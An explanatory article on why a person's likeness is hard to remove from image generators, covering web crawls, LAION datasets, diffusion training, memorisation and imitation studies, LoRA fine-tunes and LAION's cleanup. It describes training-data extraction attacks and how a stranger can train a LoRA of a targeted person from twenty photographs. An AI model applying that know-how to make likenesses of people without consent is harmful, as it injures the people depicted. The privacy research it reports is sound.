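# Withdrawing a Person's Likeness from Generative Models After Training

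## How a photograph becomes part of an image generator

An image generator is a program that makes new pictures from a written description. Developers build one by training it on very large numbers of captioned pictures, many of which come from public web pages and many of which show people. Users may then be able to type a person's name and get a new image with that person's likeness, meaning the features by which others recognise a particular person in an image or video. Some of the people concerned ask for their photographs or their face to be removed. What such a request can achieve depends on where the likeness is held, and after training it is held in several places with several owners. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) describes the route from existing works to generated pictures as a supply chain with eight stages, often with a different party in charge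 of each.

Three invented people serve as examples here. The actor has about 12,000 captioned images in the training data, mostly press photographs and film stills that give his name. The private person has twelve family photographs on a public page that a relative put up years ago and forgot. A stranger saved twenty photographs from the targeted person's social media profile and used them to train an existing generator on her face.

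### From the web page to the developer's disk

One of the twelve family photographs shows the private person beside a lake and is captioned with her name. At first it is stored only on her relative's web server. Then a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it reaches, copies the page. Much open training data comes from crawls by the nonprofit Common Crawl. According to its *About* page, it publishes a new crawl about once a month, typically with more than two billion pages, and its raw files are "immutable once written". Taking the family page down afterwards therefore doesn't change the archived copy on Amazon's servers, which anyone can download. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a site's operator can block the crawler with two lines in a file named robots.txt, but that only affects later visits. The operator is also often somebody other than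 the person pictured. The private person's photographs are on one relative's site, while the actor's are on the site of every newspaper, studio and fan that ever ran his picture.

After a crawl, someone still has to pair pictures with words. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the nonprofit LAION did this for its public dataset of the same name, which contains 5.85 billion image-text pairs. LAION's software searched the crawl's metadata for image tags, the page code that tells a browser which picture to show, and kept those with alt-text, a description that page authors write for screen readers and search engines. It fetched each picture from its original address and dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data. It then checked whether the words matched the picture using CLIP, a model that turns an image or a text into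 an embedding, a list of numbers built so that similar things have similar lists. It removed English pairs whose embeddings scored below 0.28 for similarity, and pairs in other languages that scored below 0.26. This test removed around 90% of some 50 billion images. It presumably favored the actor over the private person, since CLIP itself learned from captioned pictures and his name appears in captions far more often than hers. Suppose her twelve photographs passed anyway.

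LAION then published one short record for the lake photograph, containing an identifier, the image's web address, the caption, its height and width, the similarity score, and automatic estimates of whether the image is sexual and whether it carries a watermark. The record does not include the photograph. LAION downloaded the photographs to compute the scores and then discarded them, according to its *FAQ*. LAION therefore holds only the record, while the photograph remains on the relative's server.

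A developer who wants to train on the dataset must therefore fetch the pictures again. LAION recommends a free tool, img2dataset, which downloads each image from the list of addresses, shrinks it (to 256 by 256 pixels by default) and saves it with its caption and source address. According to PyPI's *img2dataset* page, ten machines downloaded 5.8 billion images in seven days and filled 240 terabytes. By default the tool skips pictures whose website sends a "noai" marker or one of a few similar ones, but the user can turn this off.

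If the relative deletes the lake photograph before a developer runs the tool, the tool cannot download it from that address. Deleting it later does not remove the copy the developer already has. Each team that works this way stores its own copies of the pictures, and LAION neither hosts nor links to those copies.

### What training does with the picture

Most of the generators at issue are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture step by step, usually guided by a text prompt. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design behind Stable Diffusion, a family of generators that anyone can download.

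Training on the lake photograph goes roughly like this. An encoder first compresses the picture. In Stable Diffusion a 512-by-512 image, which takes 786,432 numbers as pixels, becomes a grid of 16,384 numbers. The training software then mixes random noise into the grid, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that only static remains. A neural network receives the noisy grid, the noise level and an embedding of the caption, and has to estimate the noise that the software put in. The measure of its error, in slightly simplified notation, is

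‖ε − ε̂(z, t, c)‖²

where ε is the noise actually added, ε̂ the network's estimate of it, z the noisy grid, t the noise level and c the encoded caption. The software then nudges the network's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, in whichever direction makes the error a little smaller. Estimating the noise well amounts to estimating the picture underneath. When noise hides most of that picture the caption is the best clue left, so if thousands of captions with the actor's name accompany his face, the weights move towards settings in which the name produces the face.

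A record in the dataset is weak evidence that a particular photograph affected the weights, so the private person's position is less clear than her twelve records suggest. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* gives a batch size of 2,048, which means each adjustment of the weights averages over 2,048 pictures. The opening round made 237,000 adjustments and therefore used about 485 million pictures, roughly a fifth of the 2.3 billion English pairs in LAION-5B. Later rounds used narrower selections of large images and of images that a scoring program rated as attractive, which would have left out most small snapshots from an old family page. On these figures, perhaps two or three of her twelve photographs were used in training. About 2,500 of the actor's would have been used in the opening round alone, and his better portraits would have been used again in later rounds.

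### Why the weights are not a folder of pictures

When training stops, the developer saves the weights as a file called a checkpoint. The main weights file in CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* listing on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, is 3.44 gigabytes. That is about one and a half bytes for each picture in the 2.3 billion English pairs, enough for a letter or two of text. The downloaded copies of the pictures average around 41,000 bytes each.

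The average space per training image is slightly misleading, because the space is not divided evenly. CompVis observed some memorisation, the near-exact reproduction of a training image, for pictures that occur many times in the data. But even then the file has no entry for the picture. Each adjustment changed the weights using 2,048 images together, and hundreds of thousands of later adjustments changed them again. Each weight is the combined result of all these adjustments, and the model also uses it to draw lakes, strangers and furniture.

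Anyone who has a dataset can search the captions for a name, find the row and delete it, but nobody can cleanly locate one training example in a model's parameters, or weights, and delete it there. The critique in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) starts from this contrast. A developer can instead delete the row from the dataset and train a new model on the rest, at great expense.

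The finished model works just as well after the developer has deleted the 240 terabytes of pictures, because it doesn't look up any photograph when it generates an image. A user types a prompt, and an encoder turns it into embeddings. The program fills a grid with random noise. The network estimates the noise in the grid and the program removes part of that estimate, a cycle that ran fifty times in CompVis' own tests. In each cycle, a mechanism called cross-attention lets the words of the prompt influence every region of the grid. A decoder then expands the grid into pixels. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so a prompt with the actor's name can produce any number of portraits for which he never sat.

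### Copies, add-ons and services

Anyone can download CompVis's checkpoints and keep a complete working copy that runs on their own machine without connecting to the developer. Stable Diffusion v1-2 continued training from v1-1, and v1-3 and v1-4 both continued from v1-2, so any effect the lake photograph had on v1-1 was part of the starting point for the other three.

Outsiders can continue the training too. They start with a general model, called the base model, and train it further on a smaller set of data to produce a fine-tune. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model and produces another full-size file. A method that needs less computing power, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced for language models, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. The weights in one layer of a network form a table of, say, 1,000 by 1,000, or a million numbers. LoRA learns two thin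 tables, perhaps 1,000 by 4 and 4 by 1,000, and adds their product to the big one, so it trains 8,000 numbers instead of a million. The file of these additions is also called a LoRA.

The stranger captured the targeted person's face by training a LoRA. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that a LoRA of a person needs as few as 20 images, about 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The stranger now has the 20 photographs and the LoRA. The LoRA does nothing without the base model it was trained for, but it works with any copy of that model. If the stranger posts the LoRA on a sharing site, the site and everyone who downloads it will also have copies. The developer of the base model may never have had a picture of her, so finding none in public datasets would not protect her.

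Many people use image generators through a hosted service, where a company runs the model on its own servers and users only enter prompts. The company may have trained the model itself or downloaded someone else's. It holds the weights, can rewrite a prompt before the model receives it, and can withhold a result. Lee and colleagues observe that owners keep the most control over models they host and the least over models they release. Users keep the pictures they make, and a picture posted on a public page may be collected in a later web crawl, so the likeness may be used in training again.

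### Four things a request can ask for

"Take me out of the AI" can mean at least four things. Bogen and colleagues distinguish between removing the influence of particular data from a model and suppressing content in its output, and they argue that doing one does not accomplish the other. The photograph also leaves a record in the dataset and copies in other people's hands, so the request can mean removing those too.

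*Removal of the dataset record* means that the publisher deletes the row containing the image's address and caption. If the actor persuades LAION to delete all 12,000 of his rows, LAION removes them from the data it controls and from future releases. It acknowledges that it cannot change past releases that circulate by torrent, a way of sharing files directly between users. Models trained last year keep the same weights, so his name still produces his face.

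*Removal of influence from the weights* means that the model ends up as if it had never been trained on the photographs. Suppose a company deletes the private person's twelve photographs from its own folder and retrains its model from scratch. Her photographs have no influence on the new weights, but LAION's records remain, as do the copies of the old model that other people downloaded. The new model can also still draw her if a user uploads a wedding photograph of her as a reference image (a photograph supplied with the request) and asks for the same woman on a beach.

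*An end to recognisable outputs* means that a given service or model no longer produces recognisable images of the person. Suppose a hosted service blocks prompts with the actor's name and checks each finished picture against his face, and the check never fails. Users of that service get no more pictures of him, but the weights on its servers have not changed and the 12,000 records are still in place. Anyone with a downloaded copy of the same model can run it without the check.

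*Recall of copies held by others* means that the people who received a file destroy it. This is often the hardest measure to arrange, because parties in such a chain usually know little about anyone more than one step away from them, as Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Models in the dark*. If the stranger sent the LoRA of the targeted person to four acquaintances and all four delete it, the recall is complete, but the stranger still has the original file, with her face in its weights, and can keep making pictures with it. The twenty photographs also remain, and they are enough to train another LoRA in a quarter of an hour.

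## When a model can be said to contain a person's likeness

An image generator can produce a convincing portrait of a person in several ways, and only some of them depend on photographs of that person in the training data. A request to remove someone from a model's weights assumes that the weights contain information about that person, which is only sometimes true.

If a user asks for a woman beside a lake and gets the private person's family photograph, with the same pose and framing, that is *memorisation*, because the picture copies a training image. If a user types the actor's name and gets him beside a lake he never visited, that is *imitation*, a model's ability to produce new, recognisable pictures of a person from their name. A user who types a name that never appeared in the training captions also gets a convincing face, but it belongs to nobody in particular, because the model learned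 to draw faces in general from millions of portraits. If a user uploads a photograph of the targeted person as a reference image, her face comes from the upload.

Deleting photographs and retraining would affect these users differently. Without the lake photograph and its duplicates, the new model could not reproduce it. The model could still imitate the actor without any one of the actor's photographs, or without most of them. Its general ability to draw faces doesn't noticeably depend on any one person, and the uploaded photograph may never have been in the training data. Engineers and lawyers still disagree about whether a model's weights "contain" a photograph it has memorised, and courts have given different answers.

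### Near-copies of training photographs

The best-known evidence of memorisation comes from Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, who set out to recover training images from Stable Diffusion v1.4 using nothing but prompts. They needed a rule for when two pictures count as the same, and used the distance

ℓ₂(a, b) = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

where a and b are the two pictures and d is the number of pixel values in each. Identical pictures have a distance of 0 and the largest possible distance is 1. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG file moves it by about 0.02. The researchers counted a training image as extracted if the model produced a picture within 0.15 of it.

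Models memorise repeated pictures far more often than unique ones, so the researchers first used CLIP embeddings to find near-duplicates among 160 million training images. They took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated examples and generated 500 pictures for each, 175 million in all. Each picture started from different noise, so the 500 should normally have differed. If at least ten came out nearly identical, the software flagged them as probable copies, and the researchers compared them with the training images.

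*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* reports 94 training images found by a distance rule and another 13 found by eye, and gives the total as 109. That is about one for every 3,200 captions, in a sample chosen to make copying likely. Photographs with a recognizable person as the main subject made up 58% of the total. The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", for example, returned a near-perfect copy of that author's Wikipedia portrait. Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-copies in the training data, but the search favored duplicated images, so it was unlikely to find many others. An actor's official portrait, which hundreds of websites may reuse, is probably more at risk than a private person's lake photograph that appears once.

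A model can still reproduce an image that appeared only once in its training data, though. The researchers tested Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, a larger model that the public could not download, on the training images that least resembled any others. Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual, each of which occurred only once in its data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most unusual. A family snapshot by a lake is a very ordinary picture, which probably lowers the risk for a private person. Imagen also reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most-duplicated images the researchers tried. They read this as a much higher rate than Stable Diffusion's, but the comparison is loose because the Stable Diffusion test went 350 times further down the list of duplicates.

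The definition is deliberately strict. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, the result was entirely recognisable, but they did not count it as a copy because its distance from each of the four nearest training images was above 0.3. They added that new, recognisable pictures of a person could still harm that person's privacy. This is the bigger concern for most people who ask for removal, and a count of copied photographs does not measure it.

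A model may also hold evidence of a photograph that it could never reproduce. The same team trained small diffusion models on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures, and tried to identify each model's training pictures from its errors, which tend to be slightly smaller on pictures it has trained on. The test correctly identified 71% of the training pictures while wrongly flagging 1% of the others, and it was more accurate on better models. It would be hard to repeat for the private person because it requires a set of comparison models trained with and without her picture. Training these is inexpensive for tiny pictures but would be extremely expensive for a model of Stable Diffusion's size. Her photographs also contributed far less to that model than the CIFAR-10 pictures did to the small ones.

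The evidence on newer models is patchy. Researchers who test defenses against copying often reuse a list of 500 prompts known to trigger it in early Stable Diffusion models. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) found that only 39 of the 500 still produced a close match in Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different internal design. But because the prompts were chosen for older models, this test would miss any copying that only other prompts trigger. *MMDT* (2025), a safety benchmark for models that combine text and images, found no evident pixel-level copying in the generators it covered, but strong memorisation of concepts. Six of the generators tended to reproduce the watermark of the photo agency Getty Images.

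Some newer generators are autoregressive models rather than diffusion models. They build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes a text word by word. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) gave such models the opening part of a training image and let them complete it, recovering up to 698 training images in 5,000 attempts. These attackers already had part of each picture, whereas the attackers in 2023 had only captions, so the result does not show that copying has become easier. She is probably more worried about people who don't already have part of the lake photograph.

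### How many photographs imitation takes

Memorisation concerns particular pictures. For imitation the natural measure is the number of pictures of one person, and Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, set out to find the number at which it begins. They call it the imitation threshold:

threshold = the smallest k such that a model trained on k images of the person draws that person recognisably when prompted with the name

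The direct method would be to train a new model for each value of k. Even a search that halves the range each time would take about 17 training runs for a person with 100,000 images, which the researchers estimated would cost $10 million at about $600,000 a run. They instead compared many people within one trained model, and used the result for a person with 300 images as an estimate for anyone else with 300.

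The researchers took 400 celebrities and, separately, 400 politicians, ranging from people named in no LAION captions to people named in many thousands. They searched the captions for each name, but on average only 60% of the pictures this found showed the person. To count only those pictures, they used face-recognition software to compare the candidates with up to ten verified photographs of each person. The software turns each face into an embedding and measures cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two embeddings point the same way and around 0 when they are unrelated. In a trial run, photographs of the same person averaged at least 0.56 and photographs of different people at most 0.36, so the researchers set the cut-off halfway between, at 0.46. About a quarter of the candidate pictures were no longer online, so they estimated each total from the pictures they could download.

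Next they generated 1,000 pictures for each name, 200 from each of five prompts such as "X's face portrait". A person's imitation score is the average similarity between the faces in these pictures and the ten training photographs that resemble them most. They used only ten because a model tends to generate one version of a face. Training photographs of Samuel L. Jackson show him with different hair, beards and ages, but nearly all the generated pictures show him bald and middle-aged. Comparing them with every training photograph would have given a good imitation a low score.

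The researchers ordered the people from fewest images to most and ran a change-detection algorithm, which looks for points where the average score shifts. Scores were close to 0 for people with few images and reached about 0.5 for those with the most. The researchers took the first shift as the threshold. In some models, the algorithm found a second shift much further along.

| Model | Celebrities: first shift | Celebrities: second shift | Politicians: first shift | Politicians: second shift |
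|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 364 images | none | 234 images | none |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 364 images | 8,571 images | 234 images | 4,688 images |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 images | 9,650 images | 369 images | 8,666 images |

Politicians probably have lower thresholds because more of their pictures show them alone. Among people with fewer than 1,000 images, politicians had about twice as many single-person pictures as celebrities. The researchers suspect that version 2.1 has higher thresholds because of its text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into embeddings. They suspect this because versions 1.1 to 1.5 share a different encoder and their thresholds for politicians are nearly all the same.

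The thresholds depend on a software measure of facial similarity, so Verma and colleagues checked it against people's judgments. Fifteen participants rated 100 generated pictures of 40 celebrities for likeness on a scale of 1 to 5. Half of the celebrities were below the threshold and half above. The ratings correlated closely with the software's scores (rank correlation 0.85). Converted to a yes or no, the ratings matched the threshold's prediction in 82.5% of cases. This is good support for the method as a whole, but the threshold would still give the wrong answer about one time in six.

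One of the misses is the actress Thandiwe Newton. LAION has 172 pictures of her with English captions that use that spelling, well below 364, yet she scored 0.26, while celebrities with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04. She was credited as Thandie Newton for most of her career, and the researchers found 12,177 more pictures under that name. The text encoder gives the two spellings nearly the same embedding (a similarity of 0.96), so a prompt with one name draws on pictures captioned with the other. Aliases explained most cases of this kind.

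Some people had enough pictures but still scored low. Cacee Cobb appears in 706 images but is alone in only 6 of them, and the model did not learn her face. Sofia Hellqvist is alone in 67 of 1,296. The caption of a group photograph does not show which face goes with which name.

These cases cast doubt on the method's assumption that every picture of a person contributes equally. The method also assumes that people with the same number of images are interchangeable, and that nothing else affects both the number of images and the score. It counts a person as appearing in a picture only if the caption names them. The researchers tested this simplification on 100,000 random LAION images and judged it reasonable, but their figures give some reason to doubt it. Abraham Lincoln's face appeared in 52 of the images, and only one of those captions named him. At that rate, the whole dataset would contain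 over a million uncounted pictures of him. It is unclear how much pictures that don't name a person help a model imitate that person when prompted by name.

Verma and colleagues do not claim that their numbers carry over to other models or datasets. Their method can give a threshold only for a group, such as celebrities, and not for one particular person. They conclude, less carefully, that models cannot imitate anything that appears fewer than 200 times, although their own threshold for classical painters' styles in Stable Diffusion 1.1 was 112.

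*How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin et al., 2025), the final version of the study, answers part of the objection about assumptions. It covers four models and three datasets and puts the range at 200 to 700 images. The researchers also trained models on subjects absent from the original data, using both more and fewer images than estimated, and found thresholds within about 10% of the estimate. So the shortcut of comparing different people seems to work, at least for the models they tried.

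### What newer models do with a name

All the models in the table date from 2022. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for the leading commercial generators, whose developers don't disclose their training data. The most useful recent evidence comes from *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), which uses people's fame in place of a count of their images. *NAMESAKES* draws 1,269 names from English Wikipedia, ranging from stars to people whose pages hardly anyone reads. It compares each person's Wikipedia photograph with four portraits generated using two versions of SDXL, a successor to the early Stable Diffusion models, and two versions of Flux, a later family from Black Forest Labs.

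In all four models, the better known people were, the more their generated portraits resembled them, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53. The Flux models imitated people much less. SDXL portraits of the actress Casey Wilson had a similarity to her photograph above 0.37, while the Flux portraits stayed below 0.07 and showed a generic face. Users have speculated that Flux's developer rewrote the captions or removed personal names before training. If so, a developer could prevent much imitation by breaking the link between face and name, without deleting any photographs.

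Alper and colleagues also invented a near-miss for each name, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster, and built a test to tell real names from invented ones using only the generated faces. It checks whether a name's four portraits show the same face, and whether that face is distinct from the faces that other names produce. In SDXL's base version, the test separated real from invented names about 90% of the time for the more famous half of the names. For the least famous tenth, it did no better than chance in any of the models. Given an obscure real name or an invented one, the model draws a plausible stranger whose apparent age, sex and ethnicity fit the name.

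Anyone could run such a test on their own name without sending a photograph to anyone. The researchers warn against treating a single name's result as conclusive. They also found that the underlying similarity scores matched human judgment less well for women than for men, and less well for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. A woman trying to prove that a model imitates her may therefore have weaker evidence than a man would.

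### Twelve thousand photographs and twelve

Suppose the actor persuades a developer to retrain Stable Diffusion 1.5 without him. The training data contains 12,000 pictures of him, and imitation should end once fewer than 364 remain, so the developer must delete at least 11,637, or 97%. If his case is closer to that of the politicians, because press photographers often photograph him alone, only 233 pictures can remain and the developer must delete 98%. For version 2.1, where the celebrity threshold is 527, deleting 96% would be enough.

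Deleting half the pictures would achieve little, because the remaining 6,000 are more than sixteen times the threshold. That number is below the second shift at 8,571, so the new portraits might resemble him somewhat less, but users would still recognise him.

The search for his pictures also has to be nearly perfect. If it misses 5%, 600 pictures remain and the retrained model still imitates him. Thandiwe Newton's case shows how easily that can happen, even with only two spellings of one name. Captions for an actor's pictures also include misspellings and transliterations, and some film stills give only the character's name. A search that relies on captions would also return pictures of other people. If he matches the average in the study, a search that finds all 12,000 pictures of him would return about 20,000 rows, 8,000 of them showing somebody else. And since the threshold is an estimate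 for celebrities in general, the developer could find out whether 363 was low enough for this actor only by training the model and testing it.

A model prompted with the private person's name will most likely produce someone else's face, because her twelve pictures are only a twentieth of the lowest threshold reported for faces. Most of them are family photographs, and if several relatives appear in each, a model would learn even less from them than from twelve portraits. The thresholds are based on the number of pictures in the dataset, whether or not the developer used them all in training, so twelve is the right number to compare, even though only two or three of her pictures may have been used.

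If a person has the same name as someone famous, or a name spelled almost the same, a prompt with her name may well produce the famous person's face. It would look to her as though the model contained information about her, but deleting her photographs would make no difference.

The thresholds apply to the original training, in which pictures of any one person are a tiny fraction of the whole. They don't apply to the targeted person's case, in which the stranger needed only twenty photographs, because every adjustment made in training the LoRA used photographs of her. Verma and colleagues leave this kind of training out of their estimates. The small LoRA file contains her likeness in the fullest sense of imitation, since a user who loads it and types the agreed word gets her face.

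### A likeness from one photograph

A user no longer needs even twenty photographs of a person. In the older approach, the user trains the model on that person. Developers train newer systems once, on many other people, and the user then supplies a new face with each request.

*Adapter Shield* (2025) describes how such systems work and proposes a defense against them. The user supplies one photograph. An encoder turns it into an embedding, and an added module passes that embedding to the generator through cross-attention, the same way the prompt reaches it. As the generator removes noise, the face embedding steers each region of the picture towards that face, while the prompt sets the scene. The request does not change the weights.

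The information a generator receives about a person depends on the encoder. A general encoder such as CLIP captures hair, clothing and lighting as well as the face. Several systems, including InstantID, specify which face to generate using ArcFace, a face-recognition model built to give photographs of the same person similar embeddings regardless of pose or lighting. Alper and colleagues used ArcFace to measure whether a generated face matched the intended person.

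An embedding is a compressed description and loses some of the face's shape, so designers add more guidance. InstantID marks five points on the face and uses them to steer the embedding, and the process takes seconds (*HiFi-Portrait*, 2025). Other methods combine several photographs of the same person. *FaceSnap* (2026) works from a single photograph, mixes CLIP's features with a face-recognition embedding, and predicts the positions of facial landmarks to keep the face's proportions. A second picture can set the pose. One photograph carries less information than several, and FaceSnap's designers expect better results from several if they are merged well.

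Commercial services now routinely generate likenesses from reference images. According to Google's developer guide, *Nano Banana image generation*, its Gemini 3 Pro Image model accepts up to 14 reference images in one request, and up to five of these can be characters whose appearance the model should keep consistent. One example sends five pictures and asks for an office group photo of "these people" making funny faces. Google reminds users to make sure they have the rights to what they upload. Some users care little about such rights, as the scandal over sexualised pictures of real people made with xAI's chatbot Grok showed.

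The service can also find reference pictures by itself. According to Google's February 2026 announcement, *Nano Banana 2*, the model of that name uses images from web search to draw specific subjects more accurately. The announcement does not mention people among those subjects. Schmid's *Developer Guide* (2026) describes the feature as retrieving real images from the web and using them as visual context during generation. A service that did this for people could draw the actor from new press photographs even if its weights had never contained his likeness.

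A stored, reusable profile is a middle way between training a model on someone and uploading a photograph each time. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) compares all three approaches. Its testers trained a separate LoRA for each person on generators whose weights anyone can download, and supplied a photograph with each request to others, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. The third system, Phota, builds a profile from a person's photographs, and the testers ran it with three different generators from OpenAI and Google. Because the likeness is in the profile, deleting the profile removes it from the service, while retraining any of the three generators would not.

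### What retraining would change for each person

Removing the actor's likeness from the weights can protect him against one kind of use. If a developer deletes nearly all of his pictures, more than 11,000 of them, from the training data and retrains, users who type his name into the new model should get a stranger's face. That ends the easiest way of making pictures of him, which requires no skill and no photograph. But if the service accepts reference images, users can still get his face by attaching a photograph, and photographs of an actor are easy to find online.

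For the private person, retraining would probably make no visible difference. The model never imitated her, so prompting it with her name would produce images of plausible strangers both before and after. She may still have good reasons to ask for retraining, such as objecting to any use of her family's photographs, but it is unlikely to protect her face. Taking the photographs off the public page would do more, since someone could use any one of the twelve as a reference image.

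The weights that contain the targeted person's likeness are in the stranger's LoRA. Retraining the base model without her images would cost a great deal and change the model very little. Deleting every copy of the LoRA would remove her likeness from the weights completely, without any retraining. But the stranger would still have his twenty photographs, and a generator that accepts reference images could reproduce her likeness from just one of them, with no training.

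## Removing photographs from a dataset and its copies

Someone who wants to keep a photograph out of future image generators can start by having it removed from the datasets that developers train on. This doesn't change existing models, but developers who train on the cleaned dataset won't use the photograph. The best documented example is LAION-5B. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) lists Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen among the generators trained on parts of it. LAION has since withdrawn the dataset, cleaned it and published it again, and outsiders have checked some of the results.

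### The photograph and its row in the list

LAION-5B contains web addresses and captions but no photographs. If a relative has posted a photograph of the person on a family page, the relative can take it down, and LAION can delete the row that points to it. Both steps are needed, because taking down the photograph leaves its address and caption in the dataset, and deleting the row leaves the photograph online.

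| Who is using the data | If only the relative deletes the photograph | If only LAION deletes the row |
|---|---|---|
| A developer who downloads pictures with LAION's new list | Gets the caption and a dead address | Gets nothing |
| A developer who downloads pictures with an old copy of the list | Gets the caption and a dead address | Gets the photograph and the caption |
| A developer who downloaded the pictures earlier | Keeps the photograph and the caption | Keeps the photograph and the caption |

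LAION tends to refer people first to the website hosting the photograph. When Human Rights Watch (2024), an international advocacy group, found photographs of Brazilian children in the list, LAION replied that children and their guardians were responsible for removing them from the internet, and that this was the most effective protection against misuse. The argument has some technical merit, because deleting a photograph at its source works against every copy of the list, including copies LAION doesn't know about.

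But the caption survives in all those copies. Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) describes a picture of two boys, aged 3 and 4, in front of a mural. The caption gives their full names, ages and the preschool they attend in Perth, which don't seem to appear anywhere else on the internet. LAION's advice also assumes that the family controls the website, but schools had uploaded some of the Australian pictures, and photographers hired by families had uploaded others.

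Many links stop working without a removal request. Verma and colleagues, who studied how many pictures a model needs to imitate a person, could still download 74% of their candidate images. If the private person's photographs vanished at the same rate, three of the twelve would be gone. About 8,900 of the actor's 12,000 would remain, and it would take twelve such losses to bring him below the 364 pictures at which imitation of celebrities seems to begin. A photograph can also stay online after its link breaks, because a website that reorganises its pages may move it to a new address, where the next crawl can find it.

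Taking a photograph down can also prevent some misuse by people who don't use a dataset. Between January and March 2026, Australia's online safety regulator received more than 100 reports about anonymous accounts misusing pictures from schools' websites and social media pages, according to Human Rights Watch's *Australia School Photos Scraped for AI-Fueled Image Misuse* (2026). Much of the material was AI-generated, including sexualised deepfakes of children and staff. Removing pictures from LAION-5B would not have stopped accounts from copying them directly from a school's page.

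### The withdrawal and the new release

In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported known images of child sexual abuse among the pictures that LAION-5B links to. To avoid viewing the images, they used tools such as PhotoDNA, which compares a fingerprint of each image with databases that child-protection organisations maintain. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024) reports that they found more than 3,000 suspected images, about a third of which outside parties had validated.

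LAION took down the dataset and every derivative it knew of on 19 December. It also urged everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it, which was all it could do about the copies. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that it is hard to stop the distribution of an open dataset when no central authority hosts the actual data.

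The list was therefore already offline when Hye Jung Han of Human Rights Watch sent LAION links to children's photographs at the end of May 2024. LAION confirmed on 1 June that the photographs were in the dataset and promised to remove them. Human Rights Watch (2024) told a United Nations committee that LAION had still not confirmed the removal by 16 August. LAION released a new dataset without the photographs, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August, and Human Rights Watch then checked that the pictures it had reported were gone. Even an organisation with staff, lawyers and press attention thus waited three months for the removal of a few hundred rows, while old copies of the list kept circulating.

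Han had also asked LAION to keep children's data out of future datasets and to remove it regularly from the existing one. She told Roytburg (2024), in *AI models illegally training on real children*, that LAION had not committed to either. The second request still matters for Re-LAION-5B, because all its links come from the old list and Human Rights Watch thinks photographs of many more identifiable children probably remain in it.

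### Hashes, links and comparison files

LAION was able to clean the list without looking at any of the suspected pictures because it had already computed a hash for each image, a short string of characters that software derives from a file. Identical files always give the same hash, and changing a single pixel almost certainly changes it. LAION had computed these hashes in early 2023 to stop attackers from replacing the picture at a listed address with one of their own.

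LAION (2024) reports that it cleaned its dataset by comparing its own hashes with three outside lists and deleting each row that matched. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, supplied 2.2 million hashes of known abuse images and web addresses, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection supplied 14 million image hashes, and the Stanford researcher David Thiel supplied 3,114 more. The Canadian list matched 1,129 links, the British list 18 and Thiel's 1,714. These add up to 2,861, but LAION reports removing 2,236 links in all, presumably because some appeared on more than one list.

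LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to abuse material known to its partners, and reasons that about 1,228 of them were probably dead. Its reasoning about the dead links is plausible, but "upper bound" is too strong. An exact hash won't match a picture that a website has resized or recompressed, and no list of hashes can match an image that nobody has reported. Thiel's hashes give some indication of the size of the problem, since he supplied 3,114 and LAION found only 1,714 matching links. LAION doesn't explain the shortfall.

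The same figures suggest that LAION's advice to delete images at the source can be hard to carry out. About 1,000 links to abuse images still worked more than a year after LAION assembled the dataset, although specialist organisations already knew of the images and work to get them taken down. LAION itself calls this worrying. A family asking a forgotten hosting company to take down a snapshot has much less leverage than those organisations.

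Because matching is exact, the private person needs the right file or the right address. If she has the original lake photograph on a laptop, but the family page shrank it on upload, the two files look the same but have different hashes, so the original would match nothing in LAION's records. The address would work better. If the page has gone and nobody remembers the address, an old Common Crawl archive of the page may still contain the address.

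LAION also published a way to clean old copies. Anyone who has the original list can compare it with Re-LAION-5B and delete every row that appears only in the old one. Anyone who has downloaded the pictures can also delete the corresponding files, without downloading the rest again.

A diff that contained only the abuse links would be a directory of illegal material, and one that contained only Human Rights Watch's links would lead strangers to children's photographs. LAION avoided this by removing many harmless rows at the same time. It dropped about 65 million rows from the main version, using a combination of suspicious words in the text and a software score for sexual content, and about 176 million from a stricter version. The sensitive links are hidden among these. (The totals don't quite add up, since the announcement gives Re-LAION-5B 5.53 billion pairs, some 320 million fewer than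 the original's 5.85 billion.)

The diff's weakness is that using it is voluntary. LAION urges laboratories to switch to the new list but cannot make them, and old releases still circulate by torrent. The new versions require users to state their affiliation before downloading. A publisher that had asked for this from the beginning could at least notify recipients of deletions, as European law sometimes requires.

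### 720 children and 399 links

Human Rights Watch counts 720 children in the photographs, 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian. LAION counts 399 links, which it received in batches of 41 and 358. Readers comparing the two totals could easily conclude that LAION removed only about half of the photographs.

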